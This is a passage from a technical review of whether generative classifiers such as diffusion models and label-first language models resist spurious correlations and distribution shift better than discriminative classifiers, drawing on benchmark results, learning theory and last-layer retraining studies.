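A generative classifier still uses the background. Suppose it has learned that 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds appear over water, and that 99% of waterbirds and 1% of landbirds have a certain bill. If the two features are independent within each class and the classes are equally common, a waterbird with this bill on land has odds of 99 × (1/19) = 5.2 in favour of "waterbird", a posterior of 0.84. If the bill were less reliable, at 90% and 10%, the odds would be 9/19 and the posterior 0.32, so the classifier would label the bird a landbird.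 Li, Kumar and Pathak suggest that generative classifiers favour whichever features agree with the label most consistently, and support this with an analysis of Gaussian data.

A discriminative classifier that fitted the training distribution perfectly would also output 0.84 and 0.32, because these are that distribution's posteriors. The argument for generative classifiers therefore depends on what classifiers learn from limited data under each kind of training, which has to be determined by experiment.

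### From denoising errors to a class

Developers train a diffusion model to remove noise from images, and many such models take a class or a caption as a second input. In *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023) turned these models into classifiers without any further training. Their procedure for an image x is as follows:

1. Pick a noise level t between 1 and 1,000 and draw a pattern of Gaussian noise, ε.
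2. Mix the noise into the image: x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε. The factor ᾱ_t shrinks as t grows, so a high t leaves little of the image.
3. Run the network once for each class y. Each run gives a prediction of the noise, ε_θ(x_t, t, y), and a squared error, ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, y) − ε‖².
4. Repeat with many draws of t and ε, and average the errors for each class.
5. Choose the class with the lowest average error.

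The correct class helps because it tells the network what lies under the noise. Given the label "Bengal cat", for instance, the network can expect stripes. The link to p(x|y) comes from the training objective, which is a lower bound on log p(x|y). After some simplification it gives

log p(x|y) ≈ −E[‖ε_θ(x_t, t, y) − ε‖²] + C

where E is the average over draws and C is the same for every class. (Equation 1 in Li, Kumar and Pathak lacks the minus sign, but they too choose the class with the lowest error.) With equal priors, the posterior is a softmax over the negative average errors.

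One simplification is that the classifier weights all noise levels equally, as training does, while the exact bound gives them different weights. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues found that departing from equal weights reduced accuracy. Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026), in *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, also report that diffusion models classify worse with the exact bound. The score that works best is therefore not quite a likelihood, so the classifier follows Bayes' rule only loosely.

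The procedure also has to use the same noise for every class. Here are invented errors for one photograph of a waterbird:

| Draw | Error under "waterbird" | Error under "landbird" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 200 | 88.4 | 89.6 | 1.2 |
| t = 400 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 0.9 |
| t = 600 | 43.0 | 43.5 | 0.5 |
| t = 800 | 30.1 | 29.9 | −0.2 |
| Average | 55.7 | 56.3 | 0.6 |

The errors vary by tens of points between draws but by only about one between classes. With separate draws for each class, this random variation would hide the difference between classes. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues saw the same pattern when they tested a photograph of a Great Pyrenees against the label "Samoyed", a similar white dog. They note that even thousands of unpaired draws would not separate classes reliably.

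A classifier built on an image generator can only tell apart classes that the generator draws differently. Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, produced nearly identical pictures for Birman and Ragdoll cats, and the classifier built on it scored 45% on those two breeds. After fine-tuning on 175 photographs of them, the classifier scored 85%.

This takes a lot of computation. On a dataset of 37 pet breeds, Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues tried every breed 25 times, then tried the five with the lowest errors another 225 times. This cut the network runs per image from 9,250 to 2,050, but each image still took 18 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Even with this pruning, Stable Diffusion took about 1,000 seconds to classify an ImageNet photograph, which has 1,000 possible classes, while a ResNet-50 needs only one network run. The benchmarks of Li, Kumar and Pathak need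 less computation because most have only two classes, which takes 200 runs per image at 100 draws per class. FMoW, with 62 classes, took 8,200 runs per image. Training is less demanding, at about three days on one GPU for each image model.

### From word probabilities to a class

For text no noise is necessary, because a language model gives exact probabilities. It predicts each word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word) from those before it, and the probability of the whole text is the product of these predictions. With a class marker in front, as in the text classifier of Li, Kumar and Pathak, this gives

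log p(x|y) = Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}, y)

One pass through the network gives this sum for one class, so classifying a comment as toxic or not takes two.

Suppose the word "women" is twice as likely after the "toxic" marker as after the non-toxic one, because many toxic comments in the training data mention women. If two later words are each half as likely after the "toxic" marker, the overall ratio is 2 × ½ × ½ = ½, and the classifier labels the comment non-toxic. The mention of a group still counts as evidence, but the rest of the comment can outweigh it.

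### A first sign on ImageNet

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues applied their method to DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet, and compared it with discriminative networks trained on the same photographs. Some of these were vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a sequence of patches. The figures are accuracies in percent:

| Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet |
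|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion classifier | 77.3 | 19.6 | 64.5 | 32.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.5 | 9.4 | 69.7 | 37.8 |
| ViT-L/32 | 78.0 | 5.2 | 65.6 | 29.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.6 | 1.6 | 66.8 | 38.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.6 | 0.0 | 63.2 | 35.6 |

This was the first generative classifier to match a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and it was trained with no data augmentation beyond mirrored images. On ImageNet-A it scored twice as high as the best discriminative network, far above what its ImageNet accuracy predicts. This was the first sign of effective robustness from a generative classifier without extra training data.

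The diffusion classifier's robustness advantage appeared on only one of the three shifted test sets, ImageNet-A. On ImageNetV2, the baseline from Recht and colleagues predicts 65.6% accuracy for a classifier that scores 77.3% on ImageNet, so the diffusion classifier's effective robustness there is −1.1 points. With only 1,000 test images, that is indistinguishable from zero. On ObjectNet it did worse than both ResNets in the table. ImageNet-A is also the least fair of the three tests, because its photographs were filtered with a ResNet-50, which may count against any network that makes similar mistakes.

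The lead on ImageNet-A has also not held up well against better discriminative training. Sudakov and colleagues compared a diffusion classifier with a ViT of the same nominal size, both trained on ImageNet alone. The ViT scored higher on ImageNet-A (16.6% to 13.3%) and slightly higher on ImageNet-R (40.9% to 39.3%).

### Results on five benchmarks

The argument about shortcuts is hard to test on ImageNet, because nobody knows exactly which spurious features its classifiers use. Li, Kumar and Pathak instead used Waterbirds, CelebA, Camelyon17, FMoW and CivilComments, where the likely shortcuts are better known. They trained every classifier from scratch so that no method benefited from earlier training on other labelled images. They chose settings by in-distribution accuracy, weighting each class equally.

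Besides standard training, they tested three discriminative methods for countering shortcuts. Learning from Failure trains one network to be biased and uses it to choose the examples a second network should concentrate on. Just Train Twice trains a network, then trains another with the first one's high-loss examples repeated. The third method balances the classes in the training data. For images, they used ResNets as the discriminative networks and searched over sizes and training settings. The diffusion models used the default settings for image generation.

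The table gives accuracies in percent. "Shifted" means accuracy at the new hospital for Camelyon17, on the worst region for FMoW, and on the worst group for the other three.

| Dataset | Standard, ID | Generative, ID | Standard, shifted | Best discriminative, shifted | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
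| Camelyon17 | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative classifiers outperformed the best discriminative method in every comparison under shift, by margins ranging from 46.5 points on Waterbirds to half a point on CelebA. On CelebA, balancing the classes was enough to achieve most of the gain over standard training. The methods designed to handle shift were unreliable without knowledge of the shift. Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice both did worse than standard training on CelebA and Camelyon17.

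The generative classifiers show no effective robustness on Waterbirds, where their gain is largest. Li, Kumar and Pathak plotted accuracy under shift against ordinary accuracy for many training runs. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers fell on the same trend line as the discriminative ones, but further up it, because they were better at the task as a whole and their accuracy on the worst group rose accordingly. On CelebA and CivilComments they lay above the line. The same may be true on Camelyon17, but the results there were noisy. The diffusion classifiers were also above the line on Living-17 and, much more clearly, on Entity-30, two datasets whose test sets contain new subtypes of each class.

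On CivilComments the generative classifier had better worst-group accuracy but made more than twice as many mistakes overall, 20.2% against 9.4%. Part of this tradeoff may have little to do with shortcuts. As Li, Kumar and Pathak describe it, the text classifier compares only p(x|y) and leaves out the prior p(y), which amounts to assuming that toxic comments are as common as harmless ones, when in fact they are a minority. A classifier that flags too many comments will do better on toxic ones and worse on average, whatever features it uses. The class-balanced discriminative classifier is therefore a better comparison. Its worst-group accuracy is only 3.3 points lower than the generative classifier's, and its average accuracy is 90.1%.

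Training every model from scratch makes the comparison fair, but few people would build a bird classifier that way. Sagawa and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and got 60.0% on the worst Waterbirds group with otherwise standard training, nearly double the 32.2% in this comparison. Li, Kumar and Pathak tested a ResNet-50 pretrained this way in a preliminary experiment on CelebA. Pretraining helped, but the network did not reach the generative classifier's effective robustness. They did not test pretrained networks on the other four benchmarks.

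The diffusion models also relied on some pretraining, because they worked on images compressed by an encoder trained in earlier work. Replacing that encoder with a simple linear compression fitted to each dataset lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 79.4% to 61.7%, but it raised accuracy at the new hospital in Camelyon17 from 90.8% to 93.8% and also improved results on CelebA. The pretrained encoder therefore can't explain the overall result, though it accounts for a good part of the margin on Waterbirds.

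### Testing the explanation

If the vanishing-gradient account is right, the two kinds of classifier should have different gradients during training. Li, Kumar and Pathak measured the average size of the gradient per example on CivilComments, with toxic comments about Black people as the minority group. In the discriminative classifier, the gradient on majority examples soon fell close to zero, while the gradient on minority examples started high and then decayed. In the generative classifier, the gradient was about the same size for both groups and grew slightly over training.

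The account predicts this result for the discriminative classifier. The result for the generative classifier is weaker evidence, because the gradient of log p(x|y) stays above zero whatever the model is learning. The model could be making steady progress on the features that make a comment toxic, or equally on spelling and punctuation.

A more informative experiment changed only the position of the class marker, keeping the architecture and number of parameters the same. With the marker in front, the language model learns p(x|y). With the marker at the end, it learns to predict the text, p(x), and then the label from the text, p(y|x). Leaving out the loss on the text in this second version gives an ordinary discriminative classifier.

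| Training objective on CivilComments | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| p(y\|x) | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| p(x) and p(y\|x) | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| p(x\|y) | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Adding p(x) made no difference, so the generative classifier's advantage is not a general benefit of learning to predict text. This is surprising, because p(x) · p(y|x) and p(y) · p(x|y) are the same joint distribution, and a perfect model of either would classify identically. Real models are imperfect, however, and the two factorizations lead to different errors. When the marker is at the end, a model can predict the text very well and still get the label from a shortcut, whereas with the marker in front there is no separate label predictor that could learn one. The missing prior also makes this comparison harder to interpret, since it affects only the last row.

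The table also shows that architecture makes a large difference. The discriminative classifier in the main results, a different kind of transformer that reads the whole comment at once, reached 53.3% on the worst group. This was 17.6 points more than the discriminative language model in this table, though both had the same objective.

In a related experiment on images, Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to classify from the internal features of Stable Diffusion, and compared it with Stable Diffusion itself used as a generative classifier. The two were close on ImageNet, at 56.6% and 58.9%, but on ObjectNet the ResNet-50 fell to 10.2%, while the generative classifier scored 38.3%. So training a discriminative classifier on a generative model's features does not protect it from distribution shift. The comparison is confounded by a difference in training, however. ObjectNet has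 no training images, so the ResNet-50 presumably learned its labels from ImageNet, whereas the generative classifier had never been fitted to either dataset's labels.

Model size is another possible explanation. The diffusion model has 395 million parameters and a ResNet-50 has 26 million. Li, Kumar and Pathak found that moving up to a ResNet-152 did not help on Waterbirds or Camelyon17, and that on FMoW only the step from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 helped. But a ResNet-152 has about 60 million parameters, so the diffusion model was still more than six times as large. The text results are more convincing evidence against size as the explanation, because the discriminative classifier there was larger, with 67 million parameters against 42 million. For generative classifiers, extra size helped on FMoW and CivilComments, but on Camelyon17 a small diffusion model did much better at the new hospital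 than one 5.5 times as large.

A generative classifier also offers a way to look at what it has learned, because one can ask it for samples. Li, Kumar and Pathak generated faces from the same starting noise at successive stages of training on CelebA, and blond men became more likely as training went on. That suggests the model was loosening the link between hair colour and gender. But good samples are not necessary for good classification. An early version of the model already had 90% accuracy while its faces had obvious defects. In fact one can ruin the samples without changing a single decision, by mixing every class with the same unrelated distribution:

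p̃(x|y) = λ · p(x|y) + (1 − λ) · p_other(x)

For any λ above zero, the class with the highest p(x|y) also has the highest p̃(x|y). Classification depends only on the differences between classes, so a classifier can model the whole input poorly and still choose the right label.

### Transformers on both sides

Sudakov and colleagues repeated three of the benchmarks with transformers for both kinds of classifier, training from scratch and using the same rule for choosing settings. They also added another kind of generative classifier, which represents an image as 256 tokens, each standing for a small patch, and predicts them one by one, as a language model does. Most such models go row by row from the top left, but theirs can predict the patches in any order, and it averages log p(x|y) over 20 random orders. Each order needs one run per class, which makes this classifier up to 25 times faster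 than a diffusion classifier.

| Classifier (smaller of two sizes) | Camelyon17, new hospital | CelebA, worst group | FMoW, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative, standard training | 58.1% | 34.2% | 13.7% |
| Discriminative, balanced classes | 57.8% | 42.6% | 13.9% |
| Diffusion | 58.6% | 60.1% | 28.1% |
| Row by row | 64.7% | 57.2% | 20.5% |
| Any order | 78.3% | 60.0% | 27.6% |

The generative advantage held on CelebA and FMoW but disappeared on Camelyon17, where the diffusion classifier scored 52.5% at the larger size, against 53.8% for standard training. This is close to chance on a two-class task, though the same diffusion model got over 99% in-distribution, so modelling the whole slide did not stop it from failing almost completely at a new hospital. A discriminative network with a modified loss, called σ-stitching, did better, at 66.7% and 67.7% for the two sizes. It is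 unclear why Li, Kumar and Pathak got 90.8%, though their diffusion model had a different architecture and their results on this dataset varied a lot with model size.

Matching the architectures also has a drawback, because transformers trained from scratch on small datasets make weak discriminative classifiers. On FMoW, the standard discriminative transformer reached only 31.0% in-distribution accuracy, compared with 51.1% for the ResNets of Li, Kumar and Pathak. Those ResNets got 27.5% on the worst region with standard training, about the same as the generative transformers here. They also got 68.9% on the worst CelebA group with balanced classes, more than any classifier in this comparison. The two sets of experiments differ in too many details for an exact comparison, but a better-suited architecture seems able to close much of the gap between discriminative and generative classifiers.

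The best recent result for generative classifiers is on ImageNet, where the largest any-order model of Sudakov and colleagues reached 81.3% accuracy. DINOv2, a strong discriminative baseline that learns its features from unlabelled images before a final layer learns the labels, reached a slightly higher 82.7%. The any-order model did better than DINOv2 on ImageNet-R (53.0% to 48.6%), ImageNet-Sketch and images with added noise, but worse on ImageNet-A (23.3% to 34.5%).

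A classifier can model the whole input and still decide from a few local cues, which is a problem for the simplest form of the argument. The row-by-row models also assign a probability to every part of the image, but when Sudakov and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models on ImageNet, the row-by-row one scored 35.1% on ImageNet-R and the any-order one 46.9%. The row-by-row model was slightly better on ImageNet-A. With only a single random order, the any-order model also scored 35.1% on ImageNet-R, and its evidence for a class came mostly from isolated parts of the object. The object's full shape emerged only when the researchers averaged over many orders.

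## The view that training data and features matter more than the objective

The row-by-row and any-order models have the same generative objective, yet their scores on ImageNet-R differ by nearly 12 points. Supporters of the third view expect differences like this. They think the choice between p(y|x) and p(x|y) has little effect on robustness, and that developers should keep the discriminative objective and work on the training data and on how the network uses its features. They start with an old argument that modelling the inputs wastes data. Better, more recent evidence comes from comparisons of large numbers of trained models and from networks that fail on rare groups despite having learned the right features.

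### Vapnik's advice

Vapnik (1999), in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, advises anyone with limited data to "try to avoid solving a more general problem as an intermediate step". Classification only requires a rule for telling the classes apart. Estimating the density of the inputs is a more general problem, and a much harder one. The density is the slope of the cumulative distribution, but a finite sample gives only a step function, flat between data points with a jump at each one. Any estimate of the slope therefore depends heavily on how one smooths the steps.

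Vapnik's example is a pair of Gaussian classes with different covariance matrices. For 16 by 16 pixel images, which have n = 256 inputs, the generative approach must estimate two means and two covariance matrices, or 66,304 numbers. It then inverts the matrices, which can magnify small errors in them. The resulting decision rule has n(n + 3)/2 = 33,152 coefficients. Assuming one shared covariance matrix gives a linear rule with only 256. Vapnik reports that practitioners use the linear rule, and that Fisher recommended it even for classes whose covariances differ. With limited data, a wrong assumption can work better than a correct one if it leaves fewer parameters to estimate.

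This advice is about small samples, and Vapnik's theory assumes that the training and test data come from the same distribution. Under a shift, it is less clear that modeling the inputs is unnecessary, because such a model might help with the cases that the training data cover badly.

### How much data each classifier needs

In 1975, Bradley Efron compared how quickly linear discriminant analysis (LDA) and logistic regression approach the lowest possible error when the classes are Gaussian and share a covariance matrix. Lee and Wang, in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*, reproduce his figures and add the support vector machine, Vapnik's own method, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin and doesn't estimate probabilities. The table gives the efficiency of logistic regression and the support vector machine relative to LDA when the classes are equally common.

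| Distance between class means | Lowest possible error | Logistic regression | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.9% | 0.899 | 0.762 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.641 | 0.541 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.343 | 0.290 |

The distance is in units of the spread within a class, so the earlier example with means at −1 and +1 belongs in the first row. An efficiency of 0.641 means logistic regression needs about 1.6 times as many examples as LDA to get equally close to the lowest possible error. In the last row it needs almost three times as many. Logistic regression learns mostly from inputs near the boundary, which are rare when the classes are well separated, while LDA can use every input to locate a class mean.

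In Efron's setting, following Vapnik's advice therefore requires more data rather than less, and the method that follows it most literally does worst. But Efron's setting also guarantees that the generative model is correct, and with real data it rarely is.

Ng and Jordan, in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, dropped that guarantee in 2001. They compared naive Bayes with logistic regression, which both separate two classes with a linear boundary. Write n for the number of features, m for the number of training examples and ε for the error on new data from the same distribution. The subscript ∞ marks a classifier trained on unlimited data. Their first result is

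ε(h_dis,∞) ≤ ε(h_gen,∞)

With unlimited data, the discriminative method finds the linear rule with the fewest errors. Naive Bayes also produces a linear rule, so it cannot do better. (The proof treats logistic regression as minimising the number of errors directly, which is impractical.)

Their second result concerns the number of examples each method needs to get close to its own limit. For logistic regression this number grows in proportion to n. For naive Bayes it can grow as slowly as log n, because naive Bayes estimates the frequency of each feature separately, by counting. Suppose a spam filter should have every word frequency within 5 percentage points of the truth, with 95% probability. By a standard bound, it is enough to have

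m = ln(4n / 0.05) / (2 × 0.05²)

messages of each class. That is about 2,260 messages for 1,000 words and 3,180 for 100,000 words, so a hundred times as many words take only 40% more messages.

Small errors in many frequencies can still add up to a wrong decision. Ng and Jordan's theorem says that, with high probability,

ε(h_gen) ≤ ε(h_gen,∞) + G(O(√(log n / m)))

Here G(τ) is the probability that naive Bayes with unlimited data classifies an input correctly, but with log-odds within τn of zero. Accumulated errors could flip the classification of such inputs. The theorem requires the class priors, and the frequencies of binary features within each class, to stay a fixed distance from 0 and 1. It also requires continuous features to have at least a fixed variance within each class.

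Log n examples are enough only if G(τ) also becomes small as τ shrinks, however many features there are. This condition holds if the features are independent within each class and a fixed fraction of them differ between the classes. It can fail if only a handful of 100,000 words help identify spam, because the log-odds are then tiny compared with n.

Ng and Jordan expected naive Bayes to do better on small training sets and logistic regression to do better on large ones. Experimental results on 15 standard datasets mostly matched this. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up, mainly on datasets too small to show what would happen with more examples.

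They also explain why Efron found no such difference in speed. LDA estimates a full covariance matrix, which it cannot invert until it has about as many examples as features. Naive Bayes learns quickly because it ignores correlations between features. Ignoring them also leads to its higher final error, as when the spam filter counted "winner" and "prize" twice.

### Pretrained features and transformers

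*Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extended the theorem to more than two classes and to the loss that logistic regression minimises in practice. For a fixed number of classes, naive Bayes still needs on the order of log n examples and logistic regression on the order of n. The logistic regression result assumes features on which a linear classifier comes close to the best possible loss. Pretrained networks plausibly provide such features, so Zheng and colleagues fitted both classifiers to features from seven frozen pretrained vision networks, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

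Naive Bayes approached its limit faster in every case. However, the two regimes appeared in only half of the experiments, mostly with networks that learned from labels or captions rather than from images alone. Zheng and colleagues suggest that such training gives features that vary more within each class and differ more between classes. Their measurements support this only in part, since the two networks with the largest minimum variance within classes, MAE and SimMIM, both learned from images alone. Still, the experiments suggest that the usefulness of a generative last layer depends on how the network learned its features.

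For text, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran the most extensive comparison, in *Generative or Discriminative? Revisiting Text Classification in the Era of Transformers*. They did 2,835 runs, training transformers from scratch on nine datasets with between 128 examples and the full training set. The discriminative classifier was an encoder, which processes the whole text at once. One generative classifier was a language model with the label placed before the text, like the one Li, Kumar and Pathak used on CivilComments. Another was a text diffusion model, which learns to restore hidden words.

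The result depended on the size of the network:

- With one layer, every method was close to guessing on small training sets, and only the encoder improved with more data.
- With six layers, the diffusion model was best on small training sets and the encoder overtook it on larger ones, as Ng and Jordan would predict.
- With twelve layers, both generative classifiers beat the encoder on small training sets, and their lead shrank as the data grew.

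On large training sets, the best twelve-layer model was a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words and treats the label as another hidden word. It is hard to classify as generative or discriminative because it learns about the text as well as the label but never computes p(x|y).

Kasa and colleagues also damaged the test texts, deleting words at random or replacing them with random ones. The table shows how much of the text they had to damage before a classifier's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell by 10%, averaged over the datasets.

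| Damage | Encoder | Label-first language model | Text diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, 6 layers | 47.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| Deletion, 12 layers | 51.1% | 37.8% | 54.4% |
| Replacement, 6 layers | 37.8% | 30.0% | 34.4% |
| Replacement, 12 layers | 32.2% | 28.9% | 35.6% |

The label-first model was less robust than the encoder in all four rows, while the diffusion model was more robust in three. The diffusion model may be more robust because it was trained to recover text from damaged input. Two generative classifiers can therefore differ more from each other in robustness than either does from the encoder.

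This doesn't contradict the CivilComments result, because random damage leaves the correlation between "women" and "toxic" in place and so cannot show whether a classifier relies on it. Kasa and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to distribution shift.

### One line for thousands of models

The most direct evidence about shift is that very different models lose accuracy in the same predictable way. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended earlier work by Taori and colleagues on ImageNet models to more datasets and more kinds of model. They trained more than 3,000 models, including convolutional networks, transformers, random forests, kernel machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers. They plotted each model's accuracy under shift against its ordinary accuracy, using a scale that stretches both ends, so that a rise from 98% to 99% covers about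 ten times the distance of a rise from 58% to 59%.

On this scale the points fall close to a straight line, which explains 99.6% of the variance for 219 models on ImageNetV2 and 98.4% for 162 models on FMoW. Miller and colleagues also varied network size, regularisation, optimiser, training length and the amount of training data, from 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10. Each of these changes moved models along the same line, so it raises accuracy under shift only by raising in-distribution accuracy.

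The generative classifiers of Li, Kumar and Pathak stayed on the discriminative trend line on FMoW, so modelling the input seems to have worked there like any other way of making a classifier more accurate. The same can't be assumed for CelebA and CivilComments, because the generative classifiers lay above the line on those datasets. The model families that Miller and colleagues describe also include no classifier built on a diffusion or language model.

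Camelyon17 is a clear exception to the pattern. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the variation, but strong data augmentation reduced it. The range includes both of the conflicting results for diffusion classifiers, so one good or bad result on Camelyon17 is weak evidence about any objective.

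More data does not always move a model off the line either. Networks pretrained on ImageNet followed the same line as other models on CIFAR-10 and FMoW, but a different line on wildlife camera photographs. The effect therefore depends on which data is added. The standard example of a model that benefited from its training data is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learned to match images from the web with their captions, without modelling the pixels, and it lost far less accuracy on shifted ImageNet test sets than earlier classifiers that were equally accurate on ImageNet.

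In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined whether CLIP's robustness came from the size of its training set, the captions, the loss function or the diversity of the images. Diversity explained most of the gain in robustness, and the other factors contributed little or nothing.

Li, Kumar and Pathak largely accept this history. They write that, apart from more diverse training data, no approach had made significant progress on the problem. But they caution that such data works by making everything in-distribution. That is fine for someone who only wants a classifier to recognise drawings of dogs, since they can add drawings to the training data, but a hospital with a new staining method has nothing to add until the first slides arrive.

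CLIP's results also do not show that the objective is irrelevant once the data are fixed. DINOv2 and the any-order generative model each led on only some of the same test sets.

### Core features that the last layer underuses

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a discriminative network can learn much about the bird even when it can use the background, contrary to what the previous section's argument about shortcuts assumes. They made several versions of the Waterbirds training set, in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the images, and trained a ResNet-50 on each in the standard way. They tested each network on images with the usual backgrounds and on images of the same kinds of bird against plain grey.

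| Matching backgrounds in training | Worst group, usual backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The last network was trained on Waterbirds images that included no waterbirds on land, and it did worse than chance on the worst group. On images without the background, it classified birds about as well as the network trained on the balanced set, so it must have learned usable features for the bird.

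Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for an image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose a waterbird adds 2 to the log-odds of "waterbird" and the forest behind it subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the network classifies the image as "landbird". If the last layer gave the background a tenth of its weight, the total would be 1.7 and the network would classify the image correctly using the same features.

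Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), does this automatically. It trains a network in the usual way, freezes everything below the last layer, and then uses logistic regression to fit a new last layer to the features of a small set of images in which every combination of bird and background is equally common. The background no longer predicts the label in this set, so using it would do little to help the new layer fit the labels.

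The retraining should use images the network has not trained on. Reusing the training images works considerably worse, probably because the network has already fitted them and their features make the task look easier than it is. Kirichenko and colleagues report that DFR matches or beats the best earlier methods on the usual benchmarks for spurious features. On large ImageNet networks, the retraining takes minutes on a single GPU and reduces reliance on background and texture.

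The ResNet-50 was pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many species of bird, so its features for bills and plumage may have come from there rather than from Waterbirds. A second experiment avoids this problem with images made of two halves. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, the easy spurious feature. The bottom half shows the core feature, which is a 7 or 9 in one version, a coat or dress in another, and a car or truck in the third.

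When the top half predicted the label perfectly in training, the networks used only that half and got every image in the worst group wrong. But a new last layer, fitted to balanced data on top of the same networks, recovered the core feature with high accuracy for the digits and the clothes. For cars and trucks, which are much harder to learn than a 0 or a 1, this worked only when the correlation in training was 99% or lower.

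As in the earlier experiments on decoding features, some of this information could be present in a network that had learned nothing about it. Kirichenko and colleagues checked their results against a further baseline and concluded that the networks had learned a real representation of the core feature. This is a problem for the strongest version of the shortcut argument, in which the gradient runs out before the network learns the core feature. Enough gradient was evidently left to learn it at correlations of 95% and 99%.

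### Without a balanced set

Li, Kumar and Pathak object that someone has to know the spurious feature and label the images by it before DFR can balance them. This takes manual work and may be impossible when people don't understand what the network relies on. They therefore tested DFR without these labels, balancing only the classes. On Waterbirds, this version reached 31.6% accuracy on the worst group, slightly below the 32.2% of standard training and far below the generative classifier's 79.4%.

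Balancing the classes does nothing here because it does not change the share of each kind of bird that appears on its usual background, so the background predicts the label as well as before. Class balancing helped on CelebA, where the rare class and the spurious feature are related, but on FMoW it lowered accuracy on the worst region from 27.5% to 26.1%.

The 31.6% result shows that DFR depends on its balanced set, as Kirichenko and colleagues say, but it does not show that the network lacked the core features. The two Waterbirds experiments also differ because Li, Kumar and Pathak trained from scratch. With ImageNet pretraining, the same objective has given roughly double the worst-group accuracy, which favours the view that data and features matter more than the objective.

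The missing experiment is to train a network from scratch on Waterbirds, then refit its last layer on images balanced by both bird and background. If its accuracy came close to 79.4%, the generative classifier's main advantage on this dataset would be that it doesn't need background labels. If its accuracy stayed near 32%, the network would have failed to learn the bird's features, which would support the shortcut argument.

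## What the theory says carries over under each kind of shift

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, discriminative and generative training lead to the same posterior, so a given shift affects both classifiers in the same way. Some shifts leave the posterior correct, some make it wrong in a way that simple arithmetic can repair, and some make it badly wrong.

### Covariate shift

An exact posterior needs no correction under covariate shift, because p(y|x) stays the same, but this holds only for inputs that the training data cover. In the spam filter example, if "winner" and "prize" always appear together in the training mail, logistic regression can determine only the sum of their weights, 3.04. For a message that contains "prize" alone, the filter gives a spam probability of 0.32 if all the weight is on "winner", 0.69 if the words share it equally and 0.91 if it is all on "prize".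 All three filters match the training posterior exactly. Naive Bayes gives a single answer, 0.88, but only because it assumes independence, which the training mail contradicts.

Covariate shift can also cause trouble where the training data are merely thin. As Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) point out in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, a method with limited data may settle on a simple function that fits well where training inputs are common and poorly where test inputs are. The classic remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on each training example by

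w(x) = p_test(x) / p_train(x)

The weighted average loss over the training distribution then equals the ordinary average loss over the test distribution, because p_train(x) cancels.

Suppose that 10% of short messages and 60% of long ones are spam, and that short messages make up 80% of the training mail but only 20% of the new mail. A filter that cannot use length gives every message the same probability of being spam. Fitted to the training mail, it gives 0.20, but the best single estimate for the new mail is 0.50. Weighting short training messages by 0.25 and long ones by 4 moves the filter's estimate to 0.50. A filter that uses length learns 0.10 for short messages and 0.60 for long ones, with or without the weights.

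Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proved that under covariate shift the density ratio is the best weight for large samples if the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters gives the true p(y|x). If the model is correct, unweighted maximum likelihood is best. For moderate samples, the best weighting lies between the two.

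*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives the reason. Let θ* be the true parameters and θ any others. At each input x, the expected log-loss of θ exceeds that of θ* by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predicted distributions, which is never negative. So θ* has the lowest average loss whatever the distribution of x, and weights cannot improve on it, but they do add noise. In the example, an average over 1,000 weighted messages is about as noisy as one over 308 unweighted messages, because the 200 long messages carry most of the weight.

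*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) adds a rate for finite samples. For a large set of problems with a correct model, the loss on test data falls, up to logarithmic factors, in proportion to

Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹) / n

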